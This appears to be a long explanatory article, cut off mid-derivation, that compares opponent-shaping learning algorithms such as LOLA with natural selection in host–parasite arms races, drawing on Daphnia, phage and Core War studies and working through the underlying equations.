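# Learners That Anticipate a Rival's Adaptation Compared with Natural Selection in Arms Races

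## Two ways of adapting to a rival that is also adapting

In an arms race, each side's adaptations put pressure on the other to adapt. Dawkins and Krebs described this process in evolving lineages in *Arms races between and within species* (1979). An adaptation in predators changes the selection pressure on their prey, and the prey evolve a counter-adaptation. If this continues in both directions, it may lead to runaway escalation. Something similar happens when two machine learning programs train against each other, since each program's training changes the problem the other faces.

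Natural selection favours whichever variants reproduce best now. Some learning programs, by contrast, choose their behaviour partly for how it will change what a rival learns next, which is called opponent shaping. The rival may be an enemy, or a partner whose interests partly overlap with the program's.

### A parasite in a pond and a program in training

*Pasteuria ramosa* is a bacterium that infects the water flea *Daphnia magna*. The flea swallows spores while filtering food, the bacteria multiply in its body cavity, and the infection sterilises it and then kills it within 30 to 60 days, according to *Rapid evolution of a large structural polymorphism during a bacterial epidemic*. A given *Daphnia* clone is either completely susceptible or completely resistant to a given strain of the parasite.

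Both species leave dormant stages in the mud, so researchers can match hosts with parasites from other years. For *Host–parasite ‘Red Queen’ dynamics archived in pond sediment* (2007), Decaestecker, Gaba and colleagues cut two cores from a Belgian pond into layers covering roughly two to four years each. They revived fleas and parasites from the layers and exposed each layer's fleas to parasites from the layer below, the same layer and the layer above. Parasites from the fleas' own layer infected 65% of them on average, compared with 55% for parasites from the earlier layer and 57% for those from the later one. This modest difference was significant in the experiment that used three parasite isolates per layer, but not in the one that used a single isolate. It still fits the explanation that the parasites adapted to whichever host clones were common and became less infective as the host population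 changed.

One layer may hold 10 to 20 *Daphnia* generations, too many to show which side was following the other. In the team's simulation, which tracks single generations, the parasites that best infect a given host population live shortly after it, so the parasite adapts with a delay. Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues (*Running with the Red Queen*, 2014) count such time-lagged cycles as a form of Red Queen dynamics, which is continuing coevolution in which neither side gains a lasting advantage.

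In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) had two copies of a small language model play the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a repeated game in which a player scores more in each round by defecting, but both players score more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. When each copy trained only to raise its own score within a 20-round episode, both ended up defecting and scored 1 point each per round.

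The researchers then changed how one copy, the shaper, learned. Its rival still updated after every episode, but the shaper received a running tally of past outcomes and updated only after five episodes, on its total score across all five. That total therefore included rounds the rival played after learning from earlier rounds. The shaper finished on 3.96 points a round, out of a possible 4, and its rival finished on 0.10. During training, the shaper cooperated often at first, then cut its cooperation sharply, held it for a while at a level that kept the rival cooperating, and then let it drift down.

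The rival learned to score only 0.10, which is strange because it could have guaranteed itself at least 1 point a round by always defecting. Extra information doesn't explain this, because a copy that saw a tally within each episode but trained in the ordinary way got 1 point, the same as before. Training ran for only 200 to 300 epochs, though, so the experiment doesn't show whether the rival would eventually have recovered.

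Natural selection and the shaper differ in which effects they reward. Selection favours *Pasteuria* strains that infect more hosts and leave more spores. If a strain's spread also pushes the *Daphnia* population towards a more vulnerable state, selection doesn't favour the strain for that, at least in the simple picture. The shaper is rewarded for such effects on its rival, because later rounds count towards its total. It can learn to produce them by trial and error over a longer stretch, without an explicit forecast of its rival, so it is closer to evolution than the word "anticipation" suggests.

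### Payoffs, gradients and naive learners

A payoff is the number a player gets from an outcome, such as points in a game or surviving offspring in evolution. A strategy is a rule for choosing actions based on what has happened so far. In the games below, a strategy can be as short as five numbers: the probabilities of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round.

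Learning then means adjusting those numbers. The gradient is the list of slopes, one per number, giving how fast the player's payoff rises as that number goes up. The learning rate sets how large a step the player takes along the gradient. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, write the update of a naive learner as

$$\theta^1 \leftarrow \theta^1 + \delta \, \nabla_{\theta^1} V^1(\theta^1, \theta^2)$$

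where $\theta^1$ stands for the learner's own numbers, $\theta^2$ for its rival's, $V^1$ for the learner's expected total payoff and $\delta$ for the learning rate. The rival's numbers do appear in the formula, but as constants. A naive learner follows the gradient of its own payoff and treats its rival as fixed. It does respond when the rival changes, because it measures the gradient afresh at every step, but the response always comes afterwards. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes this kind of short-sighted training as the typical practice when several agents learn together.

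A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (Letcher, Foerster and colleagues, 2018) uses a local version, in which no player can gain by making a small change to its own strategy, because a gradient gives only the effect of small changes.

Naive learners can even fail to reach an equilibrium. In an example from the same paper, one player controls a number $x$ and tries to make the product $xy$ small, while the other controls $y$ and tries to make it large. The only equilibrium is where both numbers are zero. If both players update at the same time with learning rate $\alpha$, then $x$ becomes $x - \alpha y$ and $y$ becomes $y + \alpha x$, and the squared distance from the equilibrium grows by a factor of $1 + \alpha^2$. At a learning rate of 0.1, the pair spirals outwards,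 and the distance grows by about half a percent per step. This happens even though each player's update would improve its own result if the other player stayed still.

A naive learner is only an approximate stand-in for natural selection. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, use "evolutionary player" to mean something close to a naive learner: a player that adjusts its strategy to raise its own score without considering the other side's score or strategy. They warn that Darwinian evolution, in a population and with several genes behind a trait, is not strictly "evolutionary" in this loose sense. A population carries many variants at once, and how it changes next depends on the variation it happens to have. A result about naive learners is therefore a reason to look for the same thing in biology, but it does not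 show that it happens there.

### The two games

These are the payoffs that Foerster and colleagues use for one round of the prisoner's dilemma, with the row player's payoff first:

| | Rival cooperates | Rival defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **Defect** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

Defecting gains the row player 1 point whatever the rival does. The same is true for the rival, so the only Nash equilibrium in a single round is for both to defect, and each gets −2 instead of the −1 they would get by both cooperating. Repetition changes this because a player can respond to what the other did. The infinitely repeated game has infinitely many equilibria, including one in which both players always defect and one in which both play tit-for-tat.

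Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the rival's last move. It won both of the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran in the 1980s, and many people long considered it about the most robust strategy available. But if noise flips a single move, two tit-for-tat players can get stuck taking turns retaliating. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, ran thousands of tournaments drawing on 195 strategies. The old tournament winners no longer appeared near the top, and no single strategy did well in all of them. The appearance of tit-for-tat is therefore best read as a sign that reciprocity has emerged, not that players have found the best strategy.

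Papers give the prisoner's dilemma different payoffs:

| Payoff to a player who... | Foerster and colleagues | Garcia Segura and colleagues | Press and Dyson; Glynatsi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| defects against a cooperator | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| cooperates with a cooperator | −1 | 3 | 3 |
| defects against a defector | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| cooperates with a defector | −3 | 0 | 0 |

All three columns meet the usual conditions that the payoffs fall in the order shown and that steady cooperation scores higher than taking turns at exploiting each other. But adding a constant or rescaling cannot turn one column into another, because the gaps between payoffs, reading down, are 1, 1, 1 in the first column, 1, 2, 1 in the second and 2, 2, 1 in the third. The temptation to defect therefore differs relative to the reward for cooperating, so a score can be interpreted only alongside its payoff table.

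Matching pennies is a game of pure conflict. Each player shows heads or tails, and one of them wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ:

| | Rival shows heads | Rival shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | +1, −1 | −1, +1 |
| **Tails** | −1, +1 | +1, −1 |

The only equilibrium in matching pennies is for both players to play each side half the time, because the other player can exploit any lean towards heads or tails. The contest in the pond is more like this game than the prisoner's dilemma, because a *Pasteuria* strain does well when it matches the host's type, and the host does well when it doesn't.

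Garcia Segura and colleagues also ran matching pennies on this scale. Two naive learners averaged close to zero, but a shaper facing a naive learner got 0.99 a round and its rival got −0.99. A rival that tossed a fair coin every round would have averaged zero against any opponent, so the shaper again held a learning rival far below what that rival could have guaranteed itself. Decaestecker and colleagues found nothing so one-sided in the sediment cores. Infectivity showed no net change over the period, although parasites from later layers produced more spores and reduced their hosts' fecundity more. The comparison is loose because a pond holds many host and parasite types, and neither side's success is scored as plus or minus one.

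### What "anticipation" can mean

People use "anticipation" for at least three abilities, and they have different consequences.

A player can predict its rival's next act even if the rival isn't learning. Evolved animals can clearly do this, so natural selection can produce organisms that look ahead even though selection itself does not. *Evolution of a theory of mind* (Lenaerts, Saponara and colleagues, 2024) models a finite population playing the centipede game, in which two players take turns either passing a growing pot or ending the game by taking the larger share. In the model, individuals that reason a limited number of steps about what others will do can flourish under natural selection, given conditions that include occasional reasoning mistakes.

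A player may instead predict how its rival's strategy will change at the next update. Zhang and Lesser (2010), in *Multi-Agent Learning with Policy Prediction*, added such a forecast to gradient learning and proved that the players' strategies then converge to a Nash equilibrium in a restricted class of games. The learner prepares for its rival's next update but does not try to influence it.

A player that tries to influence its rival's adaptation goes further, because it treats the rival's next step as dependent on its own behaviour. Foerster and colleagues' method, LOLA, does this by including in the player's update a term for the effect of its strategy on the rival's next update.

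Letcher and colleagues compared LOLA with LookAhead, their name for the approach that forecasts the rival's step but takes it as given. Both methods assume the same kind of learning step by the rival, but in the iterated prisoner's dilemma LookAhead agents mostly defected, while LOLA agents played tit-for-tat. At least in this game, then, forecasting the rival's step did not produce cooperation unless the agent also treated that step as something it could influence.

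Every party to an arms race influences its rival's adaptation. *Pasteuria*, for example, changes which *Daphnia* leave descendants. The ability at issue here also requires that this influence feed back into which of the player's own behaviours persist. A fixed strategy can influence a rival without such feedback. Press and Dyson describe strategies that a player can set once and leave unchanged, while a rival that adapts to increase its own payoff does so in the player's favour. Natural selection might arrive at such a strategy without anything in the process having searched for it.

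### What would count as a biological counterpart

Influencing a rival's adaptation evidently can produce either exploitation or cooperation that evolution does not. Garcia Segura and colleagues also tried their shaper in the stag hunt, where two players do best by hunting stag together (4 points each), but hunting hare avoids the risk of hunting stag alone. Nine in ten pairs of naive learners settled on hare, and the average score was 1.30 points a round. With a shaper in the pair, both players got about 3.96. Exploitation can also turn into cooperation. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026), two agents had each learned to extort a rival by rewarding it for cooperating while keeping the larger share. They became more cooperative when they trained against each other.

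An evolved outcome could match one of these results in its strategy, its division of payoffs, or the route by which it arose. The strategy would match if, for example, an organism reciprocated as tit-for-tat does. The division of payoffs could match whatever behaviour produced it. Evolution would produce a counterpart to the 3.96 to 0.10 split if one lineage kept another below what it could get by refusing to cooperate, even as the second lineage continued to evolve. The route is the hardest to match, since a variant would have to spread because of its effect on the rival's later adaptation, with enough of the benefit returning to that variant rather than to its competitors.

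Tit-for-tat shows that the same strategy can arise in different ways. It did well in tournaments and early evolutionary simulations, and pairs of LOLA agents also arrive at it. In both cases, two such players divide the payoffs evenly. But in the simulations it spread because of its score against the strategies around it, while in LOLA it emerges because each agent's update allows for the other's. If matching strategies were enough, we would find counterparts to LOLA nearly everywhere, since many processes can produce a rule as short as tit-for-tat. If the process also had to match, we would find few, because selection makes no forecasts. A biological case can meet that standard only if the rival responds quickly enough to affect which variants survive.

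## What natural selection responds to in an arms race

Biologists describe evolution between rivals with two standard equations. The replicator equation tracks how common each existing variant is, while the canonical equation of adaptive dynamics tracks how a trait changes as new mutants replace the residents. Both equations include the rival's current state, but neither has a term for how a lineage's own change will alter the rival's next change.

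### The replicator equation

Suppose a population contains several types, and type $i$ makes up a share $p_i$ of it. The replicator equation is

$$\frac{dp_i}{dt} = p_i\,\big(v_i(P) - \bar{v}(P)\big)$$

where $P$ is the list of all the shares, $v_i(P)$ is the fitness of type $i$ in the population as it stands, and $\bar{v}(P)$ is the average fitness. A type that does better than average grows, and it grows faster the more common it already is.

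An arms race needs two such populations, each with fitnesses that depend on the other's shares. In matching pennies, let the parasites win by matching and the hosts win by differing. If $x$ is the share of parasites that play heads and $y$ is the share of hosts that do, the replicator equation becomes

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 2x(1-x)(2y-1), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = -2y(1-y)(2x-1)$$

If 60% of each population plays heads, heads parasites spread because most hosts play heads, and heads hosts decline because most parasites play heads. Heads parasites keep spreading until heads hosts have fallen to half. By then the parasites have overshot, with their share of heads at its peak and heads hosts declining fastest. The shares circle indefinitely because the product $x(1-x)y(1-y)$ stays constant, where $x$ and $y$ are the two populations' shares of heads.

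A player that forecast the hosts' decline could have eased off sooner, but the parasites can't do this because their rate of change depends only on the hosts' current strategies.

### The canonical equation

The replicator equation only reshuffles types that already exist. Adaptive dynamics lets new ones arise, and its central quantity is invasion fitness, the growth rate of a rare mutant in a population of the present residents. *An adaptive dynamics framework for microbial ecology and evolution* sets out the usual assumption that mutations are rare enough for each mutant to take over or die out before the next one appears. If mutations also make only small changes, a trait $x$ in a species whose rival has trait $y$ follows the canonical equation:

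$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \frac{1}{2}\,\mu\,\sigma^2\,\bar{n}\,\left.\frac{\partial f(x';\,x,\,y)}{\partial x'}\right|_{x'=x}$$

Here $\mu$ is the mutation rate, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the mutational steps and $\bar{n}$ is the size of the resident population. The factor of one half accounts for the half of all small mutations that go in the wrong direction and die out. The function $f(x'; x, y)$ is the invasion fitness of a mutant with trait $x'$ among residents with traits $x$ and $y$. Its slope is the selection gradient, which *The canonical equation of adaptive dynamics for life histories* defines as the derivative of invasion fitness where mutant and resident are the same.

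We take that slope by varying only $x'$ and holding the rival's trait $y$ constant, just as a naive learner's update holds the rival's numbers constant. To describe a species that responded to its own influence on the rival, we would need another term for how a change in $x$ affects the next change in $y$, and how that change in $y$ affects the species' fitness.

Leaving this term out makes biological sense because a rare mutant is too small a part of its population to affect which rivals survive. Even if it did, the residents would meet the altered rivals too, so the mutant would gain no advantage over the residents. This argument assumes that individuals mix freely, and it weakens if a mutant's descendants stay together and keep meeting the rivals they have changed.

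### How closely a naive learner matches

The replicator equation looks a lot like gradient learning, and Bouteiller, Soma and Beltrame (2024), in *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning*, work out the correspondence. Their naive learner holds one number $\theta_i$ for each action and converts these into probabilities with the softmax function, which makes $p_i$ proportional to $e^{\theta_i}$. The gradient of its payoff $v$ is then

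$$\frac{\partial v}{\partial \theta_i} = p_i\,(q_i - v)$$

where $q_i$ is the payoff of action $i$ against the rival's present strategy. The right-hand side is the replicator equation's, with actions in place of types. One learner therefore resembles a whole population of simple organisms that each stick to one action. What corresponds to the learner in biology is the population, and no organism in it has to learn anything.

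The match isn't exact, because the replicator equation applies this quantity to the probabilities and the learner applies it to the $\theta$s. The difference matters most for rare variants. With two actions whose payoffs differ by $\Delta$, the better one's share $p$ grows at a rate of $p(1-p)\Delta$ under the replicator equation and $2p^2(1-p)^2\Delta$ under the gradient. When $p$ is 1% instead of 50%, the first rate is about 25 times lower and the second about 640 times lower.

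With three actions, the replicator equation and the softmax learner can even change an action's share in opposite directions. Suppose actions with payoffs of 2, 1 and 0 have shares of 1%, 60% and 39%. Under the replicator equation, the best action's share immediately increases. The softmax learner at first uses that action less, because its preference for the common, middling action rises faster. A naive learner getting stuck on a mediocre strategy is therefore weak evidence that an evolving population would too.

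Real populations differ from both equations in other ways. Mutation constantly introduces new types, but the replicator equation cannot add a type whose share is zero. In a finite population, chance alone can remove a good variant. Bouteiller and colleagues also note that their agents persist and adjust, whereas genetic evolution works through births and deaths among individuals that need not learn. None of these differences lets selection anticipate a rival's adaptation. In their derivation, the gradient for LOLA, the method that allows for the rival's next update, is the naive gradient plus two terms, both multiplied by the rival's learning rate, and the replicator equation has no corresponding terms.

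### Escalation and fluctuation

Selection of this kind can produce different arms races, depending on what it takes for one side to beat the other. Brockhurst and colleagues distinguish three forms of Red Queen coevolution. If a parasite has to match its host at a few genes, rare host types have the advantage and the frequencies of types on both sides fluctuate, much as in matching pennies. If the side with more of something wins, as with a newt's toxin and a garter snake's resistance to it, both traits escalate. In the third form, the exploiter has to match a complex trait and chases a victim that can escape in many directions, as with the bills of crossbills and the pine cones they feed on.

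In the canonical equation, escalation means that each species' selection gradient keeps pointing in the same direction. This usually ends eventually, because extreme traits reduce fitness in other ways. Brockhurst and colleagues describe an experiment in which the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* and a phage, a virus that infects bacteria, escalated at first. They then switched to a turnover of types with no further rise in resistance or infectivity, apparently because growing resistance increasingly reduced the bacteria's fitness in other ways. In soil, where resistance reduces fitness more, the same pair showed this turnover from the start.

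Some biologists, including Dennehy (2012) in *What Can Phages Tell Us about Host-Pathogen Coevolution?*, use "Red Queen" only for the fluctuating form. Dennehy also reviews how often the race ends with the bacteria winning. A bacterium can become resistant by losing or altering the molecule a phage attaches to, while the phage has to gain the ability to attach to something new, and fewer mutations do that. He cites an estimate that in one small laboratory vessel with 15 million phages, a suitable mutant would take more than seven years to appear. Until then, selection would have no suitable mutant to favor, however strong it was.

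### Life, dinner and rare enemies

Selection can also be stronger on one side than on the other. Dawkins and Krebs called one such imbalance the life–dinner principle. A rabbit that fails to escape loses its life, while a fox that fails to catch it loses only a meal, so selection should improve escape faster than pursuit.

McLean, Herberstein and Kokko (2024), in *Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey*, tested this reasoning with a model. They measured selection as the proportional gain in lifespan from a small change in $k$, the chance that an attack ends in a kill. Selection on the prey is the stronger of the two when

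$$b < (ak)^2\,\frac{N_y}{N_x}\,\frac{m_y}{m_x}$$

where $a$ is how often each predator attacks, $N_x$ and $N_y$ are the numbers of prey and predators, $m_x$ and $m_y$ are their death rates from other causes, and $b$ is how sensitive predators are to starvation.

Suppose there is one attack per unit of time, a 50% success rate and equal death rates. With as many predators as prey, selection is stronger on the prey whenever $b$ is below 0.25. With ten prey per predator, the threshold drops to 0.025. A predator with a $b$ of 0.1 is thus under weaker selection than its prey in the first case and stronger selection in the second. The threshold drops because any one prey animal seldom meets a rare predator, which biologists call the rare-enemy principle. Since prey usually outnumber their predators, often by a lot, the life–dinner principle looks like a poor guide unless we also know the ratio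 of prey to predators.

Every quantity in the inequality describes the present. A prey species under strong selection improves quickly, but it gets no extra push from the fact that the predators are about to improve too. How fast a species adapts doesn't settle who ends up ahead either. In a second model, where the faster runner wins each chase, McLean and colleagues found that either species could lead, and it was not always the one with the shorter generations. (In partnerships, slower evolution can even bring a larger share of the benefit, which is the Red King effect.)

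### Testing hosts against past and future parasites

The comparison of *Daphnia* and *Pasteuria* from pond sediment was a time-shift experiment, in which researchers test for lag by pairing each side with rivals from its past, present and future. Bacteria and phages suit this method particularly well because they evolve in days and many survive freezing.

In *CRISPR-Cas immunity leads to a coevolutionary arms race*, Common, Morley and colleagues (2019) grew the bacterium *Streptococcus thermophilus* with a phage, moving 1% of each culture to fresh medium every day. The bacteria defend themselves with CRISPR, an immune system that copies a short piece of an invading phage's DNA into the bacterium's genome. The copy, called a spacer, lets the bacterium and its descendants recognise and cut matching phage DNA. A phage with a mutation in the matching stretch can escape.

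The team chose eight cultures in which the phage had lasted at least nine days, or about 70 bacterial generations. From each they took 12 bacterial and 12 phage clones on days 1, 4 and 9, then tested every phage clone against every bacterial clone from the same culture. These are the average proportions of bacteria infected:

| | Bacteria from day 1 | Bacteria from day 4 | Bacteria from day 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
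| **Phages from day 1** | 0.98 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| **Phages from day 4** | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.01 |
| **Phages from day 9** | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.36 |

Phages and bacteria had each adapted to the rivals they had already met. Phages from day 4 infected about three quarters of the bacteria living alongside them, but almost none of the bacteria from day 9. Bacteria from day 4 resisted most phages from day 1, but phages from day 9 infected 79% of them.

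The table also shows escalation, because phages from day 9 could still infect most of the day 1 bacteria. The pond parasites, by contrast, did worse on both past and future hosts than on hosts from their own time, as expected from fluctuation. In the cultures in the table, the bacteria gained the advantage over the phage, and by day 16 the phage had died out in 44 of the 48 cultures in the whole experiment.

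Time-shift experiments on wild populations can give different results for the two sides of an arms race. Koskella and Parr (2015), in *The evolution of bacterial resistance against bacteriophages in the horse chestnut phyllosphere*, tested 768 bacterial isolates from the September leaves of eight trees against phages from June to September. The bacteria resisted phages from earlier months better than phages from September, whichever earlier month or tree the phages came from. Earlier work on the same system had found a more specific pattern in the phages, which did best on bacteria from their own tree's recent past and less well on bacteria from further back.

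This result is some evidence that natural selection doesn't look ahead, but it is limited. A lineage that successfully prepared for its rival's next move should do well against future rivals, and the day 4 phages clearly did not. But they would have failed in the same way if selection could anticipate the rival's adaptation and the phages lacked the mutations to counter it. Five days is also about 40 generations, much longer than the single step that the simplest look-ahead learners predict. Finally, the method can detect preparation but not whether a variant spread because of how it changed the rival's later evolution, so the case against shaping rests mainly on the equations.

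### Defences that decay while nobody attacks

A simulation shows more directly why selection doesn't prepare a population for a rival's next move. In *Spectacular phenomena and limits to rationality in genetic and cultural evolution*, Enquist, Arak and colleagues (2002) modelled an actor that displays and a reactor that decides how much effort $x$ to give in response, as when a female bird decides how much to invest in breeding with a male. The actor's payoff is $x$ and the reactor's is $x - x^2$, so the reactor does best with an effort of 0.5, which gives it a payoff of 0.25.

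Every run began with 100 reactors that gave exactly 0.5 in response to any display, a policy that no actor could exploit. This policy lasted only when a single display was possible. With more displays, reactors generally ended up giving more than 0.5, and the amount rose with the number of displays. This happened because a reactor's response to a display nobody uses has no effect on its reproduction, so mutation and drift can move that response to any value. Eventually a mutant actor uses a display that draws a high response, and the display spreads. Selection then lowers the response to that display, while responses to unused displays keep drifting.

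A reactor that gives 0.7 gets 0.21, less than the 0.25 it could have guaranteed itself. This is a milder form of the result in which a shaper held a learning rival below its guaranteed score. The hold was less stable than the shaper's because displays kept replacing one another. No actor in the simulation allowed for how reactors would adapt, so exploiting an adapting rival evidently doesn't require anticipation.

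### Programs bred to beat former champions

In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) built an arms race in which a language model (GPT-4.1 mini) supplies the mutations. The contestants are programs for Core War, a 1984 game in which programs share one computer memory and try to make each other crash. In each round, the algorithm evolves a new program to do well in a battle with the champions of earlier rounds. It picks a program from a varied archive, has the model rewrite it, runs the battles, and keeps the new version if it outscores the archived program that behaves most like it. The best program becomes the next champion and never changes again.

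The model gets the rules of the game, a programming manual, the program to rewrite, and an instruction to make changes that could improve the program. It gets no battle results or description of the opponents.

Programs evolved against a single opponent generalized poorly, and on average each beat or tied with only 27.9% of a set of human-written programs. Over many rounds, the champions improved against human-written programs that the runs had never used as opponents. Champions from separate runs also came to behave somewhat more alike, though their code did not become more similar.

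A long memory of past opponents can suppress cycling without any forecast. Kumar and colleagues counted trios of programs in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and found 77% fewer when each new program faced up to ten previous champions than when it faced only the latest one. So if a learner that looks ahead cycles less, looking ahead may not have been necessary. Natural selection mostly lacks such a memory, because a parasite can't gain from beating hosts that no longer exist. Dormant eggs and spores may supply a little of it by bringing old types back.

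Digital Red Queen differs from biological coevolution in that each new program faces old champions that don't adapt to it. Even a perfect forecast of how they would adapt would therefore not have helped the program within its round.

### Is informed variation still blind?

In the textbook account, natural selection acts on mutations that arise regardless of whether they would help. Coevolution can increase the supply of these mutations. Nair, Vasse and colleagues (2019) found in *Bacterial predator-prey coevolution accelerates genome evolution and selects on virulence-associated prey defences* that bacterial prey that evolved with a predator had 2.7 times as many mutations as prey that evolved alone. Strains with unusually high mutation rates became common in 3 of the study's 12 communities. This raises the separate question of whether selection can favour the capacity to adapt, but a higher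 mutation rate still carries no information about the rival.

CRISPR spacers carry information about the attacking phage, because the bacterium copies them from that phage's genome. The language model's rewrites likewise draw on what it has learned about programming. Neither process is blind in the sense of producing variation that is random with respect to need.

A learning-aware agent such as LOLA would update differently if its rival stopped adapting, because two terms in its update would vanish. A bacterium using CRISPR would copy the same spacer either way, and the spacer would spread because it stops phages that are already present. In this sense CRISPR does not anticipate the phages' adaptation, although it responds to the present phages far more precisely than random mutation could.

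Bacteria with several spacers are a harder case. A phage has to mutate every matching stretch to become fully infective, so each extra spacer makes its next adaptation harder. A second spacer helps immediately by stopping phages that have already escaped the first. But phages evolve so fast that a bacterial lineage might also benefit within days because fewer escape mutants arise. Selection would then favor extra spacers partly because they hinder the phage's adaptation. Common and colleagues found that resistance rose with the number of spacers, but their data don't separate these two benefits.

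Unlike CRISPR, the language model could in principle add a defence against a counter that no opponent has used yet, because it might have learned how players usually counter a given strategy. In Digital Red Queen, however, the battles that decide which programs survive involve only past champions, so such a defence would last only if it also helped against them or didn't hurt the program's results. GPT-4.1 mini is also a small model by current standards. A stronger model that could read its rivals' code and was instructed to prepare for their next versions would base its variations on a forecast, even if the selection rule stayed the same.

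## How a learner differentiates through its rival's next update

The replicator equation and the canonical equation leave out how a lineage's own change affects its rival's next change. LOLA adds a term for this effect to a naive learner's update. Foerster and colleagues derived the term with ordinary calculus.

### From the naive update to LOLA

To keep the notation light, suppose each player controls a single number, $x$ for the learner and $y$ for its rival, and their payoffs are $V^1(x,y)$ and $V^2(x,y)$. With a learning rate of $\delta$, the naive update is then

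$$x \leftarrow x + \delta\,\frac{\partial V^1}{\partial x}$$

LOLA assumes that the rival is a naive learner too, with learning rate $\eta$, and predicts the rival's next step:

$$\Delta y = \eta\,\frac{\partial V^2}{\partial y}$$

The learner then tries to raise $V^1(x, y+\Delta y)$, its payoff after the rival has taken that step, instead of its payoff now. If the step is small, a first-order Taylor expansion gives a good approximation of the later payoff. It is the present payoff plus the rival's step times the slope of the learner's payoff in $y$:

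$$V^1(x, y+\Delta y) \approx V^1(x,y) + \Delta y\,\frac{\partial V^1}{\partial y}$$

Next we differentiate this with respect to $x$. The rival's step $\Delta y$ itself depends on $x$, because what the learner does affects which changes would pay for the rival. The product rule therefore gives three terms:

$$\frac{\partial V^1}{\partial x} \;+\; \Delta y\,\frac{\partial^2 V^1}{\partial x\,\partial y} \;+\; \frac{\partial \Delta y}{\partial x}\,\frac{\partial V^1}{\partial y}$$

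The first term is the naive gradient. The second is the look-ahead term, which corrects the naive gradient for the rival's next step, since a change in $x$ may benefit the learner more or less once $y$ has moved. The third is the shaping term, which multiplies the effect of $x$ on the rival's step by the learner's gain from a rise in $y$.

Foerster and colleagues dropped the look-ahead term, because they wanted to study shaping, and left its effect to later work. Substituting the formula for $\Delta y$ into what remains gives the original LOLA rule:

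$$x \leftarrow x + \delta\left(\frac{\partial V^1}{\partial x} + \eta\,\frac{\partial V^1}{\partial y}\,\frac{\partial^2 V^2}{\partial x\,\partial y}\right)$$

Zhang and Lesser's earlier method, LookAhead, instead keeps only the look-ahead term. Letcher and colleagues kept both terms in their version of LOLA.

The last factor in the LOLA rule is a cross-derivative, which measures how a change in the learner's number alters the slope of the rival's payoff, and so what the rival learns next. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, each strategy consists of five numbers, so there are 25 cross-derivatives, one for each pairing of a learner's number with a rival's.

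Something like this cross-derivative exists in nature, since faster foxes change the selection on rabbits. But it appears only in the equation for the rabbits, not in the one for the foxes.

### A worked example

Let the payoffs be $V^1 = xy$ and $V^2 = -xy$. These payoffs swap the players' roles in the game where naive learners spiralled away from the equilibrium at zero. The players start at $x = 1$ and $y = 0$, and both use a learning rate $\delta$ of 0.1.

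For naive learners, the slope of the first player's payoff is $y$, which is zero, so $x$ stays at 1. The slope of the second player's payoff is $-x$, so $y$ falls to −0.1. The pair's distance from the equilibrium grows from 1 to $\sqrt{1.01}$, or about 1.005.

Now both players use LOLA, and each assumes that the other learns at a rate $\eta$ of 1. The first player predicts that $y$ will change by $-\eta x$, which would make its own payoff $x(y - \eta x)$, or $xy - \eta x^2$. The slope of this payoff is $y - 2\eta x$, where $y$ is the naive gradient and the look-ahead and shaping terms are $-\eta x$ each. The original rule omits the look-ahead term, which leaves $y - \eta x$, or −1 at the starting point, so $x$ falls from 1 to 0.9.

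A naive player would not move here, since its payoff is zero whatever $x$ is. But a large $x$ gives the rival a strong incentive to push $y$ below zero, and a smaller $x$ weakens that incentive. The second player's slope under LOLA is $-x - \eta y$. With $y$ at zero this equals its naive slope, so $y$ again falls to −0.1. The distance from the equilibrium is now $\sqrt{0.9^2 + 0.1^2}$, or about 0.906.

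The distance changes by the same factor at every later step:

| Terms both players add to the naive gradient | Factor per step | With $\delta = 0.1$, $\eta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| None (naive learners) | $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$ | 1.005 |
| Shaping only (original LOLA) | $\sqrt{(1-\delta\eta)^2+\delta^2}$ | 0.906 |
| Look-ahead only (LookAhead) | $\sqrt{(1-\delta\eta)^2+\delta^2}$ | 0.906 |
| Both | $\sqrt{(1-2\delta\eta)^2+\delta^2}$ | 0.806 |

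The assumed rate of 1 is ten times the players' true learning rate of 0.1. If they assumed the true rate, the factor would be 0.995. They would still converge, but they would take about 930 steps instead of 47 to cut their distance from equilibrium to 1% of its starting value. A wrong guess about the rival's speed can therefore help, at least in this game. With a learning rate of 0.1, the pair converges for any assumed rate between roughly 0.05 and 20, so $\eta$ serves more to set the strength of the correction than to predict the rival's learning rate.

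The second and third rows of the table are identical because the players' interests are exactly opposed. Whenever $V^2 = -V^1$, both terms equal $-\eta\,\frac{\partial V^1}{\partial y}\frac{\partial^2 V^1}{\partial x\,\partial y}$. So in a zero-sum game such as matching pennies, we can't use this kind of calculation to tell whether learners settled down because they forecast their rival's step or because they influenced it.

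### Where shaping and look-ahead part

The two terms can differ when the players' interests partly overlap, but a single round of the prisoner's dilemma doesn't show this. Let $x$ and $y$ now be the players' probabilities of cooperating. With Foerster and colleagues' payoffs, the learner expects $-2 - x + 2y$ and the rival expects $-2 - y + 2x$. Neither expression contains a product of $x$ and $y$, so every cross-derivative is zero and both extra terms vanish. A LOLA learner would therefore defect just as a naive one does. It cannot change the rival's incentive, because the rival gains 1 point by defecting whatever the learner does.

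Repetition lets the learner make its cooperation depend on the rival's. In a simplified repeated game, suppose the rival cooperates in each round with probability $y$. The learner cooperates with probability $r$ if the rival cooperated in the previous round, and otherwise defects. Over a long game, the learner cooperates in a share $ry$ of the rounds, so the average payoffs per round are

$$V^1 = -2 - ry + 2y, \qquad V^2 = -2 - y + 2ry$$

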